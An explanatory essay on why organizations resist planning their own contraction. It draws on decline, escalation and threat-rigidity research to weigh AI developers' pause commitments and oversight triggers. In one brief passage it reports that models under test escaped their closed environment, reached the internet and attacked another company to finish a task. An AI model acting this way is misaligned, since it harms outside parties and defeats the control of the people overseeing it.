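# Why organizations resist planning their own contraction, and what that means for AI pause commitments

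## What contraction, pausing and committing in advance mean

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised in writing to stop work on a model if its dangers exceed what their safeguards can handle. An organization that makes such a promise is planning its own contraction, meaning a deliberate reduction in what it does, makes or sells, whether temporary or permanent. Researchers who study businesses and public agencies have found that managers rarely plan to shrink their organizations and often notice trouble late, which is a reason to doubt that AI developers would keep their promise.

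Events in 2026 did not settle the doubt. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research, Semafor reported. Yet OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped some of its training in August and again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

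A promise to pause matters most when the danger has arrived and the company would rather carry on. Anthropic did something very like pausing after it had given up its promise to pause, but that doesn't show the promise was unimportant. Anthropic chose the date and terms of its delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific security incident lay behind it. OpenAI's pauses followed real incidents and are better evidence of restraint, though OpenAI also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

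### Contraction, decline and failure

Decline is a loss of resources that an organization did not choose. *Organizational Decline Research Review* (Serra, Pinto and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a sustained deterioration of an organization's resource base and performance. An organization fails when it can no longer do what it exists to do, usually because it has run out of money.

A restaurant that loses half its customers is in decline. If the owner then closes on Mondays to save on wages, that is contraction, and if the owner still can't pay the rent, the restaurant fails. A restaurant can also contract without declining, as when the owner closes on Mondays even though every table is full, because the cooks are exhausted and somebody is going to get burned.

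Freeman and Cameron (1993), in *Organizational Downsizing*, complained that scholars had often confused downsizing, the management field's nearest term for contraction, with decline and with layoffs. This confusion makes the research harder to apply to AI, because much of it concerns organizations that were already in trouble when they shrank. Anthropic was far from that kind of trouble when it announced the training delay. It had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, ABC News reported, and its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement.

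A company can contract in one activity while it grows in all the others, so contraction has to be judged activity by activity. Some cases are still doubtful, such as a six-week delay in training. The delay counts as a small contraction because the company does less training in those weeks than it otherwise would have, and gives up time that it values. But a skeptic could fairly call it rescheduling, since the company may run exactly the same training in January on the same chips.

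### How developers make and use a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer owns it in the form of a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, explains that each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful output. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

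Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer passes enormous quantities of text, images and other material through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), pretraining is often the stage that needs the most computing power and data. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but few refinements.

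Developers then refine the base model, a stage they call post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score attempts by checking the answer or running the code. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied.

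According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a question. Earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A developer that stops only pretraining can therefore keep making its existing models more capable.

A promise to pause only training would not reduce the risks of testing. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing got out of the closed test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them complete the test (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

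A company's staff can also use a model before its public release, or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 guide to the company's safeguards, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders see little of it, but it can speed up work on the next model even if the current one never goes on sale. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase, ABC News reported.

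Developers release AI models in two ways. With a closed model, customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on computers the developer controls or rents. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and keep them.

### Pausing, scaling down and withdrawing

A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or internal use of a model. Scaling down is a lasting cut in the computing power, staff or spending that a developer devotes to more capable models. Withdrawal means taking a released model out of use.

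| Act | What stops | Who bears most of the cost | How hard it is to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Some work on a model, for a time | The developer, which loses time against rivals | Easy: staff start the work again |
| Scaling down | Part of the effort behind future models | Employees, suppliers and investors | Slow: the developer must hire, buy and build again |
| Withdrawal | Customers' use of an existing model | Customers and businesses that rely on the model, and the developer through lost sales | Easy for a closed model, if the customers come back |

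In public debate, "pause" often means something much larger, a halt to AI development across the whole industry. Amodei (2026) rejects that kind of pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's chief executive can consistently oppose a general halt while his company delays one training run.

Two developers can also announce pauses but stop quite different things. Anthropic delayed pretraining but kept selling its existing models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In August OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it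 uses a new model to improve later ones, which Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Customers might not notice that wait, because it pauses one kind of internal use.

A pause is technically simple to end, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can restart from the latest one, but they still lose time. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", arguing that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. By that reasoning, how much a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on whether its competitors pause too.

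Pausing can be hard to distinguish from scaling down. According to Rojas, during its delay Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The transfer was part of a pause if those employees return when pretraining begins. Otherwise, Anthropic has scaled down its work on advancing models, even if hiring elsewhere keeps the company as a whole growing.

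Withdrawal is the only one of the three that takes away something people already use, so customers have a reason to fight it. Withdrawing an open-weight model has almost no effect. The developer can delete its own download page, but nobody can recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Even withdrawing a closed model may not remove everything derived from it, because other developers may have trained smaller models on its answers (called distillation), and those models keep working after the original is gone.

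### Plans, predictions, promises and rules

A company that says "we will stop if this becomes dangerous" may be stating a plan, a prediction or a promise. The difference matters if the danger comes and the company carries on. If it was a plan, the company has changed its mind, as it was free to do. If it was a prediction, the company was wrong about itself. If it was a promise, the company has let down the people who relied on it, and they have grounds for complaint. Under a rule that others enforce, the company's wishes no longer decide the matter, because a regulator can block the work or punish the company for continuing.

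AI developers have made statements of each kind, sometimes together. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It also predicted that it would have to "hit pause" again, but because this was only a prediction, nobody could accuse the company of bad faith if it didn't.

Written policies mix the categories too. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain what they will do if their models reach dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as setting out how companies "plan to manage risks", though parts of them are plainly worded as promises. Anthropic (2026) was unusually open about the distinction when it announced version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It called the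 safety targets in its new roadmap "public goals" and contrasted them with "hard commitments". The company publishes these goals as plans and then grades itself on them.

Amodei writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This remark is harder to classify, because it may be a promise or a forecast of what he and his colleagues would do. Either way, the condition is what the company's leaders believe, so an outsider could hardly show that it had been met. Amodei also wants laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Others would enforce such a law, but in November 2026 it was still a proposal.

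### Conditional commitments and external triggers

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met, where whoever made the promise also judges whether the condition has been met. For example, someone might promise to take a taxi home if they have more than two drinks. The weakness of this promise is that they have to count their drinks when drinking may already have impaired their judgment.

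An external trigger is a rule under which an outside body or an automatic test starts the contraction. Some cars, for example, have a lock that tests the driver's breath and keeps the engine off above a set level of alcohol, even if the driver feels sober. How tightly the lock binds the driver depends largely on who controls it. A driver who fitted it voluntarily and knows how to disconnect it is bound little more than the one who promised to call a taxi.

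Anthropic's old policy was a conditional commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the policy set out levels of capability, the safeguards each level would require, and a commitment to pause. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to carry out the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic itself judged whether its models had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, although Semafor called the arrangement a "binary trigger". Anthropic could also change the policy, because it had written it.

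Outside scrutiny does not by itself turn a conditional commitment into an external trigger. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly an employee's access. If an evaluator can inspect the work and report on it but cannot halt a training run, the company will find it harder to ignore a warning, but it still decides whether to stop.

### The question

To keep a promise to contract, an organization must first recognize that the condition for contracting has been met. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

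Recognizing a problem is no use unless the people who see it can get the attention of those with the authority to stop, and the organization knows how to stop without wrecking what it means to keep. The organization also needs a reason to keep its word when doing so would hurt it. Anthropic's leaders doubted they still had such a reason when they dropped the pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

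## Why organizations deny decline and carry on too long

An organization can break a promise to cut back without deciding to, because its managers may never admit that the time has come. Decline denial is the failure to notice, admit or act on signs that an organization must cut back. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Unlike a manager in denial, who thinks things are going well enough, a manager who escalates may know that they are going badly.

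Whetten (1979), in *Organizational Decline*, found that very little of what management scholars knew about shrinking organizations came from systematic research. Most of the writing consisted of case studies, armchair analysis of other people's case studies, and advice. Whetten blamed the long postwar boom, during which managers had little experience of shrinking and business schools trained them for expansion. A typical textbook told students to settle disputes over money by finding a solution that benefits everyone, which is hard when there is less to share every year. Whetten's 1980 article on decline became a starting point for the field, but more than thirty years later Serra, Ferreira and de Almeida (2013), in *Organizational decline*, still called the topic "largely neglected".

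### How managers miss bad news

Bad news often starts near the bottom of an organization and weakens as people report it upward, even when nobody lies. Suppose a sales representative loses three customers in a month. The representative tells the regional manager that two of them may come back. The regional manager reports a slow month to head office, which shows the board a chart of annual sales on which the loss is too small to see.

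Something like this happened at Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines that William Starbuck and Bo Hedberg described in 1977. Its top managers regarded mechanical calculators as the company's key product. Some engineers and junior managers knew how quickly electronic calculators were advancing, but their knowledge did not reach the top. Facit gathered information from its own customers, who liked mechanical calculators, and had no routine for asking buyers of electronic ones. Starbuck and Hedberg saw this failure to notice change as a by-product of success. An organization develops programs for handling recurring problems, and these "programs remain in use after the situations they fit have faded away", in a line that Whetten quotes.

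Sometimes leaders do see the figures showing decline but don't believe them. Whetten recounts a 1974 study by Rodekohr of school districts with falling enrollments, where several superintendents refused to accept that the data were valid. Some were new to the job, but others seemed unable to take the information in. Falling enrollment is among the clearest warnings an organization can get, since a district can count the local children years before they start school.

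Whetten thought that fast-growing organizations were especially likely to miss the signs of decline. They have plenty of practice at solving crises, but so little experience of decline that they tend to discount its symptoms. Slow-growing organizations watch their figures more nervously and notice decline sooner, though they may not have enough money in reserve to do much about it.

A manager who accepts the figures can still call the loss temporary. Charles Levine, who studied public agencies with shrinking budgets, called this habit the "tooth fairy syndrome" in a 1979 paper on cutback management, the work of moving an organization toward using less and doing less. In Levine's account, few people at first believe that the cuts are real or will last, and most expect someone to provide the money. *Responding to Crises* (Starbuck, Greve and Hedberg, 1978) traced crises themselves to misperceptions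 by an organization's members. Managers who expect a loss to be temporary put off maintenance and new investment, and if it lasts, the organization is weaker when they finally have to act. Their expectation can be reasonable, since many losses are temporary and a permanent one can look identical for the first few months.

Budgets and careers make decline harder to admit. An organization that expects to grow hires people, signs leases, borrows money and hints at promotions, and a forecast of decline puts all of these in doubt. Whetten adds that Americans had come to treat growth as proof of personal merit, so a manager who admitted decline seemed to be admitting incompetence. The most capable people also tend to leave first, which gives a manager another reason to keep quiet about the trouble.

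Few people inside an organization gain by proposing cuts. Levine pointed out that managers who ask their staff to help plan cuts are asking the people with the most to lose, who will naturally defend themselves. Whetten describes a year when New York State cut its university system's budget and most campus presidents spread the cut evenly across departments. One president instead evaluated every program, cut some severely and gave others more, and lost the job because of the uproar among professors, students and alumni. An organization can last surprisingly long if its members keep quiet. The Federal Metal and Non-Metallic Mine Safety Board of Review lasted until its executive secretary admitted in a front-page interview to having no work.

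An employee who proposes stopping a training run at an AI developer has a similar problem. Colleagues on the project would feel the loss immediately, but nobody could identify the people the pause had protected.

### What can still help at each stage

Weitzel and Jonsson (1989) divided organizational decline into five stages, with denial at the start. In the adapted version of their definition in Hotel Intel's *If we catch the signs in one of the early stages*, decline begins when an organization fails to recognize or neutralize its problems, or to adapt to pressures that threaten its long-term survival. By that definition, an organization can be declining while its income is still rising.

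| Stage | What happens | What could still help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blinded | Managers do not see the pressures that threaten the organization | Good information |
| Inaction | Managers see signs of trouble but wait | Prompt action |
| Faulty action | Managers act, often in haste, and choose badly | A change to the right action |
| Crisis | Earlier failures have used up most of the organization's money and goodwill | A thorough reorganization, which is the last chance of survival |
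| Dissolution | The organization can no longer recover | Nothing that would save it, though managers can still close it in an orderly way |

*The Saturday Evening Post* is an example of faulty action. The American magazine's subscriptions rose sharply between 1944 and 1946, which raised production costs and squeezed its profit margin. The managers increased the subscription price, readers left, and the magazine stagnated and then declined, according to a 1976 study by Roger Hall that Whetten summarizes. The managers had noticed a problem and acted on it, so an earlier warning about the profit margin might not have saved the magazine.

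Weitzel and Jonsson built their scheme by combining earlier research. They did not measure how many organizations pass through each stage or how long they stay there, so the scheme is not a basis for predicting how long a company has left. It does help explain the purpose of a promise to pause. A developer that makes one is trying to get through the first two stages in advance by deciding what information will count and how it will respond.

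### What bankrupt companies did

Donald Hambrick and Richard D'Aveni (1988) compared 57 large companies that went bankrupt with 57 similar companies that survived, using figures from the years before each bankruptcy. They examined performance, slack (the spare resources that let a company absorb a bad year), how actively each company changed the markets it was in, and how well those markets could support it. The bankrupt group was already weaker in performance and slack about ten years before bankruptcy.

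These companies then tended to swing between doing very little and doing far too much, which doesn't look like simple denial. They had too little slack to absorb a big move that failed. Threat rigidity, the tendency to fall back on familiar responses under threat, fits the quiet periods but not the bursts of activity. Their markets also worsened abruptly near the end. Hambrick and D'Aveni called the whole process a downward spiral.

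*Top Team Deterioration as Part of the Downward Spiral*, a later paper that again compared 57 large bankruptcies with 57 matched survivors, reports that the two groups also diverged in the makeup of their top management teams. The differences widened over the bankrupt companies' last five years. It is hard to tell cause from effect here, because a weak team may ruin a company, but good managers also leave a company they can see is failing.

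So most of these companies had years to act. We can't tell from their accounts whether the managers failed to see the weakness, or saw it and had no good way out.

### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw (1976) produced the best-known evidence on escalation. About 240 business students each played a senior finance executive at a company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million. The other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw the next five years of results, which Staw varied so that the chosen division had done either well or badly. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

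Students who had made the first choice themselves, and then learned that it had gone badly, gave the failing division about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division got between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people put in more money to justify their own earlier decision. In standard decision theory, who made that decision shouldn't matter, because it doesn't change what the next dollar will earn.

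Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's story to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The researchers did not ask participants to write a short justification of their first decision, as Staw's students had. They argued that writing it would also have improved participants' memory of the facts, making the comparison harder to interpret. But if escalation comes from a wish to justify oneself, leaving this step out may have mattered a good deal.

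FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists this failure beside a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. That replication was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Earlier attempts had also produced mixed results. According to Białek and colleagues, researchers found escalation in simulated managerial decisions but not in marketing decisions, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

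Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled several decades of studies in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, people escalated more when they were personally responsible for the first decision and when they had already sunk money into it. Such an average can overstate an effect, because journals have tended to prefer positive results. Personal responsibility probably makes some people escalate in some circumstances, but nobody can yet say reliably which ones.

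Schultze (2012) found in two experiments that participants who were responsible for starting a course of action evaluated information about it with a bias toward reinvesting, and that this bias explained part of their extra spending. One remedy would be to let somebody else decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied the records of 132 California banks and found that after senior managers left, the banks set aside more money against bad loans and wrote more of them off, presumably because the new managers had no reason to defend loans they had not made.

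These findings are a problem for conditional commitments, because the leaders who judge whether a model has become too dangerous to continue with are often the people who decided to build it.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent real money on the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York State for about two decades, whereas participants in laboratory experiments spend imaginary money in a single sitting.

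LILCO announced the Shoreham plant in April 1966 and put the construction cost at roughly $65 million, according to News 12. Mazza (1980) reported in the New York *Daily News* that LILCO's projection had reached $2.2 billion by 1980, but gave the original estimate as $261 million, so the size of the overrun depends on which original estimate one uses. The plant never generated electricity commercially, and LIPA, the public authority the state set up to take it over, puts its cost at nearly $5.5 billion. LILCO's own figure, in an audit by the New York State Comptroller, was $5.6 billion, and the company reported another $965 million in decommissioning, closure and property costs.

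Jerry Ross and Barry Staw (1993) used the case to study why organizations persist and how they eventually withdraw. They looked for causes in the project, the psychology of the decision makers, social pressure, the organization and its political surroundings. A half-built reactor has almost no resale value, for example, so stopping meant writing off nearly all the money spent. Managers who had championed the plant in public had staked their reputations on it. As the spending grew, the company's survival came to depend on the plant.

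Regulation may also have given LILCO a reason to keep building. In 1980, Mazza reported, the state's Public Service Commission said it wanted to investigate possible mismanagement and warned that the company, not its customers, would pay for any "imprudent steps". Abandoning the plant then could have looked like an admission of mismanagement.

In May 1988 LILCO agreed to hand over the Shoreham plant to the state for $1 and to pay more than $400 million to decommission it. In return, the state guaranteed the company 5 percent rate increases in each of the next three years, so it could abandon the plant without going bankrupt (Los Angeles Times, *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*). Federal regulators issued a full-power operating license for the plant eleven months later, in April 1989. By then, Judge Stephen Williams wrote for a federal appeals court, LILCO had fought citizens, environmental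 groups and several levels of government for more than two decades.

### When carrying on is not denial

Some managers carry on because the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic's quick biology tests could not settle how dangerous its models were. Outsiders can tell uncertainty from denial partly by how managers treat evidence. Managers who are really unsure look for evidence that could settle the matter and can say beforehand what result would change their minds, while those in denial question the bad figures and accept the good ones without checking them.

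Whetten distinguishes two kinds of managers who misreport decline. Some knowingly conceal bad figures from shareholders and bankers, while others cannot accept the figures and adjust them until they match what they sincerely believe. The resulting accounts could look alike. Suffolk County alleged deliberate deceit when it sued LILCO, claiming that the company had lied to state regulators to win rate increases and keep building. The parties signed a settlement in February 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989). Better information may help managers who are deceiving themselves, but those who are deceiving others already have the information, and it takes an auditor or a whistleblower to reveal it.

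Carrying on can also be reasonable. Suppose a power plant costs $1.5 billion to build and will be worth $1 billion once it runs. It isn't worth starting. But once the owner has spent $1 billion, finishing the plant costs only another $500 million, so it makes sense to continue. The money already spent matters only because it has reduced the remaining cost.

The sum is only as accurate as the estimate of what remains to be spent. An owner who underestimates that amount every year can reason correctly from the estimates and still go bankrupt. LILCO's 1980 projection for Shoreham was too low by more than $3 billion. LILCO's managers may therefore have given little weight to past spending and been far too optimistic about the future, which would be a different mistake from the one Staw studied.

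Organizations can also quit too early. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguished persisting with a failing project from giving up too early on a promising one, and found that the two errors affect a manager's later willingness to escalate in different ways. To be certain of never persisting with a failing project, an organization would have to constantly abandon promising ones.

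### Is denial visible only in hindsight?

Studies of companies that have already collapsed can overstate denial, because someone who knows the outcome can pick out the gloomy memo that proved right and ignore a dozen others that proved wrong. This objection applies to Shoreham and to most of the case studies that Whetten reviewed. Probst and Raisch, in *Organizational crisis*, examined the 100 largest corporate crises of a five-year period and found that most of the companies had grown and changed too quickly. But a list of crises can't show how many other companies grew just as quickly and prospered.

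Hambrick and D'Aveni avoid part of the problem because they compared failed companies with survivors and used figures from before anyone knew the outcome. But they chose the companies by outcome, so their study can't show how likely a weak company was to fail. Suppose that 100 companies out of 10,000 go bankrupt within ten years, and that an early weakness appears in 80 percent of those companies and in 20 percent of the rest. The weakness then appears in 80 companies that go bankrupt and 1,980 that survive. A manager who saw it and predicted survival would be right about 96 percent of the time, so it would be unfair to call that prediction denial.

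Experiments like Staw's don't depend on hindsight. The researcher controls who makes the first choice and what results people see, so if the groups treat the same bad news differently, that is evidence of bias, whatever would have happened to the company later. The California bank records allow a similar comparison outside the lab, because they show how different managers dealt with the same old loans. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, since a bank with many bad loans may replace its managers for that reason.

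*Hard lessons from hard times* (2010) recommends that researchers also follow organizations forward in time, through growth as well as decline. It treats decline as one phase in an organization's life.

An organization can make denial easier to spot by writing down, before the results arrive, what figure would count as trouble and what it will do in response. If results reach that figure and managers explain it away, others can recognize the denial at the time. A developer's published safety threshold could expose denial in the same way if it were precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic found its thresholds too ambiguous for even people inside the company to tell.

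## How organizations behave when they feel threatened

Managers who accept that their organization is in trouble may look for something new to try, or do more of what they already know how to do. The second response is a problem for an AI developer that has promised to pause, because what it knows how to do is train models. Researchers have made opposite predictions about which response managers will choose, and they still disagree after more than forty years.

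### The threat-rigidity thesis

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations all become less flexible when something threatens their vital interests, a tendency they called threat rigidity. Under threat, people use less information, control passes to fewer people, and everyone falls back on familiar responses.

People under stress notice less. A driver whose car starts to skid may brake out of habit and not hear a passenger shouting to steer. *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of reading notes on the threat rigidity paper, lists ignoring warnings and failing to follow directions among the effects on individuals.

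How a group responds to a threat depends on whom its members blame and whether they expect to win. If they blame an outside threat and think they can beat it, they draw together, support their leader and press one another to agree. They also ignore unusual solutions and play down objections. The prediction reverses if they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose. In that case they drift apart, the leader's position weakens and dissenters speak up, according to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper.

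The psychologist Irving Janis blamed some famously bad decisions on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to avoid conflict. Staw and colleagues noticed that every group in Janis's cases had faced an outside threat, so the threat may have been the original cause of the bad decisions. They also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not make its decisions worse.

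Losing information and tightening control can reinforce each other in an organization. Suppose a software company hears that its largest customer may leave. Messages arrive faster than senior managers can read them, so the managers read only those from people they already trust. The chief executive takes over decisions that a product manager used to make, but knows less about the product. The product manager might have suggested rebuilding the feature that customers complain about. The chief executive hasn't heard the complaints but remembers that a discount kept the last unhappy customer, so the company offers another.

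If the customer is leaving over price, the discount is the right answer and the chief executive has found it quickly. Staw and colleagues expected rigidity to help when a threat resembled earlier ones, and to do harm when conditions had changed so much that past experience no longer applied. *Organizational decline and innovation* (2014), a later theoretical paper, likewise describes how either rigidity or innovation can lead to recovery or to a downward spiral.

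Staw and colleagues based their conclusions on a review of existing research, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The fields they reviewed used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control, which they admitted made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Anything that narrows an organization's information has to work through meetings, reports and rules rather than a nervous system, so research on stressed individuals can suggest that organizations become rigid, but can't demonstrate it.

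### Why losses might make managers bolder

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests the opposite. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often their present position, and they take more risks to avoid a loss than to increase a gain. Offered a guaranteed $500 or a coin toss for $1,000, many people take the $500. Faced with a guaranteed loss of $500 or a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, many of the same people toss the coin.

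Richard Cyert and James March had made a similar prediction about companies in 1963, in their behavioral theory of the firm. Managers have an aspiration level, a target based on the company's past results or those of similar companies. When results fall below the target, managers search for solutions and become more willing to take risks, so those at the software company would go looking for the complaints.

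For a long time, there was little evidence for either side. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six studies showing that below-target performance affected how much risk companies took. Four suggested that companies took more risks as results worsened, and two that they took fewer.

### The target and the survival point

March and Zur Shapira offered a way to reconcile the predictions. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) reported that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to critical performance targets. March and Shapira proposed that managers' attention shifts between the aspiration level and a survival point, at which the organization fails. Managers focused on the aspiration level take more risks the further they fall below it, while those focused on the survival point take fewer risks the closer they get to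 it.

Suppose a company wants to earn $10 million a year and will collapse if it loses $10 million. If it earns $7 million, it is much closer to its target than to collapse, and its managers may bet on a new product. If it loses $8 million, one bad bet could make it collapse, so the managers hold on to their cash.

In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) found that 71 percent of managers preferred the riskier option for returns below their target when the possible losses were not ruinous. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64 percent switched to avoiding risk.

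Audia and Greve tested the idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They treated expanding a shipyard as the risky choice, because the machinery is hard to resell and the companies guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. They estimated each company's target from its own past results. In the best estimate for return on equity, a measure of profit, the old target had a weight of 0.1 and the latest result had a weight of 0.9. By this estimate, targets fell quickly after a bad year. A company that aimed for 10 percent and earned nothing would then aim for 1 percent.

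The smallest companies expanded less the further their profits fell below the target. The largest companies either expanded more or showed no clear reaction, depending on the measure. Audia and Greve reasoned that a large company can survive many bad years, so its managers can focus on the target. They controlled for cash flow, so the small companies were probably not just short of money. The study covered only eleven companies in one industry, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

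Contraction can be either the risky choice or the cautious one. For a shipbuilder, caution meant not expanding. Shimizu (2007) treated selling off part of a business as the risky choice, and found that American companies did this more as their performance worsened, but that the effect tapered off. Shimizu explained this by applying the behavioral theory to small losses and threat rigidity to large ones. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, objects that Staw and colleagues meant any threat, including one that is far from endangering the company's survival.

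So we can't tell whether managers will pause just from predicting that they will be cautious. An AI developer might see a pause as the safe course, or as an untested move that gives its competitors an opening.

### Losing money and losing control

Prospect theory and threat rigidity may also describe different kinds of threat. *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) separates the features of a threat that matter in each theory. It compares a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to particular actions with one in which an organization's characteristics alter the effect. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, both directly and in combination with those characteristics, but opportunities did not.

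*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) explains more fully how prospect theory differs from threat rigidity. Prospect theory predicts bolder action when managers are losing resources, such as money. Threat rigidity predicts that managers will stick to established practice when they are losing control, that is, when they no longer understand how their actions affect what happens to them.

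George and colleagues illustrated the distinction with earlier case studies. A university that might lose funding adopted new budgeting practices, while activist organizations that feared losing control adopted the structures and procedures their supporters expected. George and colleagues also borrowed the economist Richard Thaler's example of people who doubt they can resist spending, and so put money into Christmas club accounts that pay little or no interest. A company that binds itself to pause similarly gives up possible gains to protect itself from its own later choices.

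Many threats involve both kinds of loss. George and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 to 0.56 between managers' perceptions of the two, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They argued, but did not test, that managers who can't tell which kind of threat they face will take separate actions to suit both readings, some substantive and some symbolic.

### Newspapers and digital media

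A threatened company can also become more willing to invest in something new while becoming more rigid in how it works. Clark Gilbert (2005) studied newspaper companies facing the rise of digital media and distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organization works once it has the money. Newspapers whose managers saw digital media as a threat did start to spend on it, but the same sense of threat made their routines more rigid. Such a newspaper might pay for an expensive website, then have the same editors fill it with the same articles on the same daily schedule.

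Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit. The unit's managers could see digital media as an opportunity because others, worried about the threat, had already funded it.

Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues repeated the work with case studies of German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, and agreed with only part of it. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of their paper, reports that the prospect of a loss made managers more willing to spend only when they felt moderate control. With too little control they may have thought spending was pointless, and with too much they may have seen no urgency. The prospect of a gain could also make managers more willing to spend if they felt in control, whereas Gilbert had thought a sense of threat was necessary.

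Gilbert's distinction between changing how an organization allocates resources and changing its routines helps in judging how a developer responds to danger. A developer that creates a large new safety budget has moved money, but it may not have changed how it decides whether a training run should continue.

### How strong the evidence is now

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat rigidity. They found that the theory was popular, but that researchers had done little to develop it and had often neglected its assumptions. They called for clearer definitions of the threats that produce rigidity and the conditions under which it appears. They also wanted better methods for tracking its effects over time and from individuals up to organizations.

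Threat rigidity is hard to test, partly because researchers can rarely watch managers use less information. De Schryver points out that they usually study risky decisions instead, which are easier to observe but rare. If a shipbuilder doesn't expand, its accounts won't show whether its managers were too stressed to think of alternatives, as threat rigidity suggests, or calmly considered every alternative and decided to save money.

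Recent evidence is mixed on whether threats make organizations more cautious. In *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025), 95 Scandinavian managers chose between leaving a business unchanged and changing it for a less certain result. They took more risks when they stood to gain than when they stood to lose, as threat rigidity predicts. But the paper also cites Saebi and colleagues (2017), who found that firms were more likely to change their business models under threat.

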